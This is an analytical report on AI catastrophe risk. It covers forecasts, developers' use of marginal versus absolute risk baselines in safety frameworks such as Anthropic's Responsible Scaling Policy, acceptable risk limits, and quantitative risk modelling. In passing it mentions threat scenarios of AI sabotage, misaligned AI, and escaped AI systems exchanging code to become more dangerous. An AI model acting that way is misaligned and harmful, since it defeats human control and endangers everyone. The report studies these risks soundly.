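For humanity to survive in the long run, the yearly risk must fall substantially and soon. If that takes 5,000 years, humanity will almost certainly not last long enough to benefit.

One objection is that later centuries could be worth more than this one, for example because more people will be alive. If value grows steadily, with the second century worth twice as much as the first and the third three times as much, removing this century's risk is worth six times the value of the first century instead of one. That is still tiny compared with the thousands of centuries in the table.

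This century's risk still matters under Thorstad's argument, because an extra century of human life is worth a great deal and people alive today have their own reasons not to want a catastrophe. But anyone who relies on a vast future to justify reducing risk now must also explain why the danger will fall. Even without a time of perils, a lasting reduction is better than a temporary one. Halving the risk in every century, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12, would raise the average survival time from 5 centuries to 11.

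### Can faster progress lower the total?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a reason to expect yearly risk to fall. They also argue that faster technological progress could make humanity safer in the long run, even if it brings dangerous technologies sooner.

In the simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on which technologies exist. The total danger is the yearly risk at each stage of technology times the years spent at that stage, added up over all stages. The chance of surviving forever is again e raised to the power of minus this total.

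Suppose humanity faces a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe for 100 years, until it develops technologies that make it safe. The yearly risks sum to 1, which implies a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 39 percent. If progress stops partway through, the 1 percent risk continues forever and catastrophe is eventually certain. Faster growth can lower the total risk even if it raises the yearly risk at first. People who care mostly about the next few decades may therefore have more reason to slow technology down than people who care about the distant future.

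This conclusion can fail if safety policy does not keep up with technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, precautions improve on a fixed timetable while technology makes the world more dangerous. The sum of the risks stays finite if technology grows slowly enough, but faster growth outpaces the precautions and makes the sum infinite, so catastrophe becomes certain.

They expect a sensible government to do better than a fixed timetable. As people get richer, they gain less from another dollar of consumption and place more value on staying alive, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk would first rise with new technology, then fall as people spent more to reduce it. Expecting rapid growth would strengthen the effect, because a richer future is more worth protecting.

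Some risks come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention research on dangerous viruses and building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They suppose the yearly risk from such work is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time the work takes, so the total risk stays the same, as with Bostrom's urn. If the power is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and so doubles the total. Better policy could still offset the increase.

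The model offers a reply to Thorstad by showing how a time of perils could end, but it doesn't show that the present one will end. That depends on whether spending more on safety reduces the risk fast enough, and on whether governments spend close to the right amount. Competing companies and countries may spend too little, because each gets the full benefit of its own progress and bears only part of the risk. The case for acceleration is weakest when the danger comes from building a new system before anyone understands it, as many people fear with AI.

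### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI vary widely, partly because people are predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at its start. The institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast for such a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

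People at AI companies have given much higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent (Fortune, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

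| Forecast | Event | Period | Chance | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, median | More than 10% of people die | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| Experts, median | More than 10% of people die | Mid-2026 to 2050 | 2% | 0.09% from 2031 to 2050 |
| Experts, median | More than 10% of people die | Mid-2026 to 2100 | 5% | 0.06% from 2051 to 2100 |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | Ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% on average |
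| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not specified | 25% | None |

Hubinger's 1 percent a year is an average over the decade, not an estimate for next year. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also said current risks are low, so he presumably expects most of the danger to come later in the decade. If it all came in the last five years, the risk in those years would be at least 2 percent a year. Extending the average to a century would give a 65 percent chance of extinction, but Hubinger did not predict that.

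Amodei's remark is even harder to convert to a yearly risk, because both the period and the event are unclear. His figure would mean about 1 percent a year over 30 years, but 0.4 percent over 75. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of human extinction in the next few decades, while TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes it to include misuse of AI and threats to society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control. Elon Musk's widely quoted figure of about 20 percent has the same problem.

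Hubinger's forecast is the easiest to compare with the experts' because its event and period are clearly defined. The experts' figures imply about a 0.8 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over the same ten years. Hubinger's estimate is more than 12 times as high, and it is for a much worse event.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress could explain some of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts to suppose that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their median forecasts rose to 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, which works out to a little over 2 percent for the next ten years. Hubinger's figure is still more than four times as high. People who work on preventing AI catastrophes may know more about the dangers than other experts, but people who already feared these catastrophes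 are also more likely to choose that work.

Skeptics doubt that AI would kill everyone. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argues that an AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also value its existence, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. He worries more about people using AI to harm one another. Such harm could meet the institute's definition of a catastrophe without coming close to extinction.

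Estimates are much higher when less severe outcomes count as catastrophes. In a study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be over 85 percent. If a single event would trigger all 18, the chance could be little more than 10 percent.

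The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts from leading AI models, using the same threshold of 10 percent of humanity. In September 2026 the median forecast was 0.01 percent for the next 12 months, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. These imply an average yearly risk of 0.01 percent in the first year, 0.14 percent for the rest of the period to 2030, 0.29 percent from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14 percent from then to 2100. Spreading the total for 2100 evenly over the years would give 0.18 percent a year, about 18 times the forecast for the coming year.

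That rise and fall looks like a time of perils, but the fall is far too small to make the long-run future safe. If the models' rate for 2051 to 2100 continued indefinitely, the average wait for an AI catastrophe would be about 700 years, or about 1,600 years at the human experts' lower rate. Humanity might survive and recover from most such catastrophes, so these are not estimates of how long it will last.

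## Do AI developers limit the total risk or only what each model adds?

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe cover all developers' systems together, but each developer decides only about its own. Many developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability or risk requires. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found thirteen such frameworks, at least six of which considered how much risk a model would add to what competitors' models already posed. Anthropic once promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. Since February 2026, it has argued that no company can keep the total risk low on its own, and it no longer makes that promise unconditionally.

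### Three baselines

A developer can compare a new model with a world without modern AI, its own previous model, or competitors' models. The choice can greatly change how much risk the new model appears to add. In this invented example, the new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack to 4 in 1,000.

| Baseline | Yearly risk at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
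|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| The developer's last model | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The most dangerous competing model | 3.8 in 1,000 | 0.2 in 1,000 |

The absolute risk is 4 in 1,000 in all three rows, but the marginal risk is 15 times as large in the first row as in the last.

Developers have good reason to measure marginal risk, because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances that nobody can test. To measure a difference, researchers can give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well they do on a laboratory task. They can do this without knowing how many terrorists exist, but they need that number, or something like it, to judge how much the difference matters. If AI makes an attack 1.42 times as likely, a risk of 1 in a million barely changes,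 while a risk of 1 percent rises to 1.42 percent.

Marginal risk also shows what a decision would change. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one may protect nobody.

Other industries also use marginal risk, usually to keep safety from getting worse. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. The US nuclear regulator accepts small increases in a reactor's risk, but it also compares them with the reactor's total risk.

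### How ten small increases pass

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent without modern AI. Developers agree to release a model only if it raises that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points over the most dangerous model already available. They then release ten models, each adding 0.09 points.

| Release | Yearly risk afterward | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no AI |
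|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.19% | 0.09 points | 0.09 points |
| 2nd | 0.28% | 0.09 points | 0.18 points |
| 5th | 0.55% | 0.09 points | 0.45 points |
| 10th | 1.00% | 0.09 points | 0.90 points |

All ten models pass, and the yearly risk ends up ten times as high as it began. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a decade is almost 10 percent, up from 1 percent. If the developers had kept the world without AI as their baseline, they would have rejected the second model.

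A limit stated as a percentage of the existing risk would be worse, because the increases compound. If each model may be 20 percent riskier than the last, the risk could reach about six times its original level after ten releases and 38 times after twenty.

Developers can also get a large increase past a limit of this kind, even unintentionally, by taking smaller steps, just as a reactor's owner could split one big change into ten. Five companies that each release two models a year would go through the whole table in twelve months, but each would see only its own two small increases. A yearly limit on the combined increase from all companies would close that gap.

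Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn about this kind of risk creep. They call the fixed baseline "pre-AI" and the moving one, which includes the most dangerous models already available, "post-AI". With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that judging models by their marginal risk could lead to risk creep.

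A fixed baseline does not solve the problem if each developer tests its model alone. Ten developers could each show that their model adds 0.09 points to the risk in a world with no other AI. If those risks were independent, the ten models would together add about 0.9 points. To limit the total, someone has to compare the world with all the models to the world with none.

### What the frameworks allowed

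The six frameworks in GovAI's review differed in how openly they used competitors' models as a baseline. The table gives their positions as of October 2025. "Open-weight" models are ones that anyone can download and run.

| Developer | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards in a similar case, if this did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk |
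| Google DeepMind | It could relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | It counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools |

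OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would first have to confirm "rigorously" that the competitor's model was dangerous and poorly protected. It would also have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share evidence that they were.

That last condition prevents a company from becoming the worst, but still lets it lower its safeguards almost to the worst company's level. For example, a company whose safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests might respond to a competitor that stops 90 percent by lowering its own figure to 91. It would still be the more careful of the two, but it would let through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. OpenAI could make such a change only if it judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

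Meta's test has a different weakness. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, a terrorist could use either one to carry out an attack. Neither model would then be essential to the attack, so on a literal reading of the test, neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

Google DeepMind had moved slightly the other way. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted certain protections might depend on whether other organizations did. It removed that sentence in September, but still said that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry uses them.

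The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, separates security measures, which stop people from stealing a model, from safety measures, which stop it from causing harm in use. As Williams and colleagues read it in their brief, the Code seems to let companies compare their models with open-weight ones when they decide on security. This makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than a free one. The Code leaves it unclear whether companies may make the same comparison for safety. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the ambiguity probably doesn't come just from a careless reading.

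### When matching a competitor leaves the total unchanged

A company that wants to lower its safeguards without raising the total risk has to establish that a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would make no meaningful difference.

Judging a model's capabilities is difficult even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model had definitely passed the capability threshold that required them. A company would know much less about a competitor's model, since companies keep some of their safeguards secret and public test results may not be comparable. Commercial pressure also tempts a company to overrate a competitor's capabilities and underrate its precautions, and both mistakes favor weaker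 safeguards.

Whether the total stays the same also depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions:

- **Awareness.** People who want to do harm know about the competitor's dangerous model. If half of them know only the more famous model, and that company lowers its safeguards to match, twice as many can get help.
- **Low switching costs.** They can easily use the competitor's model instead. An open-weight model may need expensive computers and technical skill, while a popular chatbot needs neither.
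- **No complementarities.** Having both models is no more useful than having one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because one model may be able to do the part of a task that the other cannot.

The total risk from accidents depends on how many people use each model. Suppose a careless company's chatbot has weak safeguards and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 users a year, for example through bad medical advice, while a careful company's chatbot has strong safeguards and harms 1 in a million. If the careless company has 10 million users and the careful one has 90 million, together they harm about 190 people a year. If the careful company weakens its safeguards to match, the total rises to 1,000, even though its chatbot is no worse than one already on the market.

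Loss of control over an AI system is more like the accident case than the misuse case, because each poorly protected system adds another chance of escape. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

The competitor's model may itself depend on the company's earlier decisions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists ways the company acknowledged speeding up its rivals. Other developers train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, use those models in their own research, and learn from its discoveries. Its success also attracts investment to the field. A company could therefore release a model, have a competitor copy it without the safeguards, and then find that its next model adds little to the risk from the copy. The company's contribution would be much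 larger if it were measured against the world before its first release.

### Three developers and one catastrophe

Some critics reject marginal reasoning about catastrophes altogether. They argue that if a laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of another equally careless laboratory does not excuse it. Marginal reasoning, done correctly, does not excuse it either. One such laboratory has an 11 percent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two together have a 21 percent chance, so the second adds about 10 percentage points.

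The critics also argue that marginal risk cannot be very small when only three to ten companies are building the most advanced AI. If the total risk is unacceptable, a third or a tenth of it probably is too.

This is a reasonable approximation when the total is small, but it fails when the total is large. Imagine three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome. It is safe with a probability of only 10 percent, in which case it prevents anyone from building a dangerous one later. The calculation goes as follows:

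1. The chance that none of the three builds such a system is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore 99.2 percent.
2. The first system is fatal nine times in ten, so the total risk is 0.9 × 99.2 percent, or 89.3 percent.
3. With only two developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 96 percent, and the total risk is 86.4 percent.
4. Removing one developer therefore lowers the risk by 2.9 points.

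| Developers | Total risk | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully report that the world would be only 2.9 points safer without it. Those contributions sum to 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the 89.3-point total. The sum is so small because one developer's withdrawal makes a difference only if both of the others fail to build the system, which happens 4 percent of the time. If all three stopped, the risk would fall by the full 89.3 points, but examining one developer at a time would not reveal this.

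If each developer had a 1 percent chance of building such a system, the total risk would be 2.7 percent, and removing one developer would cut it by 0.9 percentage points, or about a third. Each developer's marginal share looks smaller as catastrophe gets closer to certain. A rule that lets any developer proceed if its marginal risk is small could therefore be most permissive when the danger is greatest.

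Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines. Exposure at any two would have caused a fatal cancer, so each mine could argue that the worker would have died even without its asbestos. In some jurisdictions all five mines would still be liable, because otherwise none would be.

The example assumes that the other developers' behavior stays fixed, and the result can change if it doesn't. More developers may intensify the race. If the two remaining developers would take more care without the third, so that their systems were safe 20 percent of the time instead of 10, removing the third would cut the risk by 12.5 percentage points, to 76.8 percent, instead of by 2.9 points. However, an extra developer adds less risk if all the systems use similar technology and share its flaws.

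People who work at safety-minded companies often defend their work on different grounds, arguing that their presence makes a catastrophe less likely. In the same model, if the third developer's system would be safe half the time, and each developer that succeeds is equally likely to be first, adding it to the other two lowers the total risk from 86.4 to 76.1 percent. The world is then better off with the third developer taking part, at least if the others don't speed up or cut corners in response. But lowering the risk doesn't show that what remains is acceptable, and a 76 percent risk of everyone dying is still intolerable.

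### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched capability levels with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

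The commitment had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, but said it would consult governments first. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk.

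Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went further by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most dangerous capabilities, the industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following" them alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier promise as reducing absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That makes the old policy sound stricter than it was, given the exception for competitors.

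Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- It had become hard to tell whether models had passed a threshold. They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
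- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favored competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but concluded that this would defeat their purpose. Admitting the problem was more honest, but it also means Anthropic has left itself free to continue if the risk becomes high because several companies are reckless.

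The current text is version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest in early December. It requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all of the company's publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must analyze the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks overall. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

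If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, must both explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

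These rules make it harder to invoke marginal risk quietly. They don't limit the risk that the board and the trust may approve.

Anthropic still has two firm commitments to delay, both for models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has close competitors and even one of them cannot make the argument, which is the case where the total risk is likely to be highest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the policy leaves it free to do so.

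Mowshowitz welcomed the August risk report's treatment of both absolute and marginal risk, and praised the company for disclosing embarrassing mistakes. He was less impressed by its conclusion that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test, and summed up part of the argument as "You should see the other guy." He also expects Anthropic and other leading companies to revise or get around any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, which would give thresholds the same weakness as a moving baseline.

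In its February report, Anthropic defined "absolute" risk as the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a useful test of whether Anthropic's conduct would be acceptable if everyone adopted it, but the result can be far from the actual total. If Anthropic and four other developers each posed an independent 0.1 percent risk, the total would be about 0.5 percent. If one of the other four developers instead posed a 2 percent risk, the total would be about 2.4 percent, but the figure based on Anthropic's practices would still be 0.5 percent.

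### Adding up "low" and "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated risks in words. It rated both the risk from sabotage by AI models and the risk that AI would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

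Nobody can add these risks up without knowing what probabilities the words stand for. If "very low" means 1 in 1,000 a year and "low" means 1 in 100, the four risks could total 1.3 percent a year, or about 12 percent over a decade. If the words mean 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the total is at most 0.013 percent a year, or 0.13 percent over a decade. Both readings fit ordinary English. The verdicts also have no stated time period, so "low" might describe the risk over the next few months or for as long as the models are in use.

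Describing risk in words can also hide how much it has grown. Anthropic put the overall risk for Mythos Preview, a more capable model, at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk could have doubled or tripled and still been called "very low".

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the estimate at "low" and attributed the earlier increase to greater uncertainty after those incidents. The new rating therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from more dangerous models and how much from learning that the earlier estimate had been too confident. If the earlier estimate was too confident, the older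 models were also riskier than Anthropic had thought, and a running total of the risk would need correcting from the beginning.

Outside reviewers have questioned some of the verdicts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research with access to unpublished material. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict that the risk was "very low", partly because a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

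Successive reports would be hard to combine even if they gave numerical risk estimates. Each report covers all the models in use at the time, so the same model may appear in several reports, and adding their totals would count its risk more than once. The figures to combine instead are the hazard rates for each period between reports.

Anthropic did give numbers for one threat in August, a new biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance that any one capable group would try to make such a weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone would then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per group. For ten such groups, the range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest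 and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes. He thought even the highest was too low. Anthropic still rated biological risk "low", although the highest overall estimate was 400 times the lowest.

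## How much total risk from AI would be acceptable, and can it be estimated?

Even if Anthropic replaced its risk ratings of "low" and "very low" with numbers, readers would still need a limit to compare them with. Choosing that limit is a moral and political decision about how much danger people should have to live with. Telling whether AI developers stay within it takes evidence, and a limit can be well justified even if nobody has that evidence.

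### Who may choose the limit?

A company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk on behalf of everyone the model could harm, even if it never states how much. Unlike mountaineers, who can consent to the dangers of a climb, these people cannot opt out of a global catastrophe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit. Whoever sets it must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all three.

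In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) agree that the limit on acceptable risk should come from a democratic process. Until regulators act, they want each developer to set and document its own limit, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Developers already set a limit implicitly when they choose their safeguards, but outsiders can't easily see what it is.

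Governments have so far not specified an acceptable probability of catastrophe. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by a model's abilities instead of by the chance of harm. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is more specific about severity. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it concerns events that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law sets no limit on the probability of such an event.

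A limit also needs to specify a time period and whose risk it covers. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10 percent chance per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If that chance stayed at 10 percent every year, the chance of at least one such attack within a decade would be 65 percent. If the limit applied separately to each of five developers, and their risks were independent, the combined chance could reach 41 percent in a single year.

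Koessler and colleagues' sample threshold limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of a cyberattack of a given size. Because it limits only marginal risk, total risk could still gradually rise unless the baseline stayed fixed and the limit covered all systems together.

### Ordinary accidents and extinction

Risk limits in other industries offer a starting point. Koessler and colleagues report that British regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

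These figures are meant to protect individuals from accidents that most of the population would survive. If everyone would die together, each person's risk of death equals the chance of extinction. A yearly chance of 1 in a million would look broadly acceptable to each person, but with 8 billion people alive it means 8,000 deaths a year on average. This average reflects a small chance that everyone dies in the same year, rather than deaths every year.

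Measuring AI risk in units borrowed from another industry can also be misleading. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If that limit applied to each copy of an AI model, and a million copies ran around the clock, it would allow almost nine catastrophes a year.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that the limit on extinction risk should be much stricter than the one regulators apply to reactor meltdowns. He would require developers to show that they meet it before they go ahead. A limit of 1 in 100 million a year, for example, would allow an average of 80 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Evan Hubinger's forecast for the next decade averages more than 1 percent a year, which is more than a million times that limit.

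The physicist Adrian Kent went further in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. They had theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Some also pointed out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without disaster. One team calculated from this record that the chance of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

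Kent replied that, with 6 billion people alive, this bound still allowed up to 120 deaths on average. A laboratory would hardly get permission for an ordinary experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. He calculated that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10^15 a year, and lower still if future generations are counted.

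| Yearly limit on the chance of extinction | Average deaths per year | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (British "unacceptable" level) | 800,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million (British "broadly acceptable" level) | 8,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million (example of a stricter limit) | 80 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10^15 (Kent) | 0.000008 | 1 in 10 trillion |

The 120 deaths were an upper bound from the cosmic-ray record, and the true risk could have been zero. But Kent was right that evidence good enough for an ordinary hazard can be far too weak when everyone could die. However, nobody could show that an AI system meets his limit. By Bishop and colleagues' reasoning, an assessor with a 1 percent doubt about a safety claim can't vouch for a risk below about 1 in 100, however strong the claim, unless other evidence limits the risk if the claim is wrong. AI developers also have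 no equivalent of the cosmic-ray record, which showed the results of many natural versions of the same experiment.

### How much risk could large benefits justify?

Kent's comparison suits a collider, whose benefits are mainly scientific. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considered a technology that could make everyone many times richer. In the paper's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk but preserves the gains already made.

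One of Jones's cases goes as follows:

1. A year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in that year. Put well-being at 6 today and at 0 if everyone is dead.
2. Under *logarithmic* preferences, the same percentage rise in consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. A year of 10 percent growth adds 0.1.
3. A 1 percent risk of losing everything costs 1 percent of current well-being. At first that is 0.06, less than the gain of 0.1, so society uses AI.
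4. As people get richer they have more to lose. After 40 years well-being has reached 10, a further year's risk costs 0.1, and society stops.

By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, but the chance that everyone has died along the way is 33 percent.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Under logarithmic preferences, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar. If doubling consumption instead cuts that value to a quarter, society stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4.4 percent. Jones also found that people with these more cautious preferences would accept much more risk if AI greatly reduced deaths from other causes, because AI would then save lives as well as endanger them.

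Accepting a risk once does not commit anyone to accepting it again. Suppose the person with logarithmic preferences is offered 55 times their current consumption at a 33 percent risk of death. Accepting gives a 67 percent chance of a well-being of 10, worth 6.7 on average, which is better than the present 6. If the same offer comes again, a 67 percent chance of 14 is worth only 9.4, less than the 10 the person already has. The gain in well-being is still 4, but the person now has more to lose. Anyone who kept accepting would probably die within a few rounds.

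Jones's 1 percent a year is ten trillion times Kent's limit. Most of that gap comes from the assumed benefits, which are as uncertain as the dangers. Even if AI brought 10 percent growth, people with different preferences would disagree about whether a total risk of 4 or 33 percent was worth taking, and all of them would bear it. An economist can work out how much risk each set of preferences would accept, but not whose preferences should prevail.

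### Building an estimate from its parts

Checking whether a risk limit is met requires estimating the risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They have applied it to cyberattacks and also intend it for biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. They do not claim that it works for damage that spreads gradually through society, such as job disruption.

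Analysts first list combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks there were 560, from which they chose a small representative set. They then estimate the yearly damage without AI, using past incidents, and work out how AI would change each part of the calculation:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

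Small changes multiply. In this invented example, AI raises each of the four numbers by a fifth, which doubles the damage.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.4% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $41 million |

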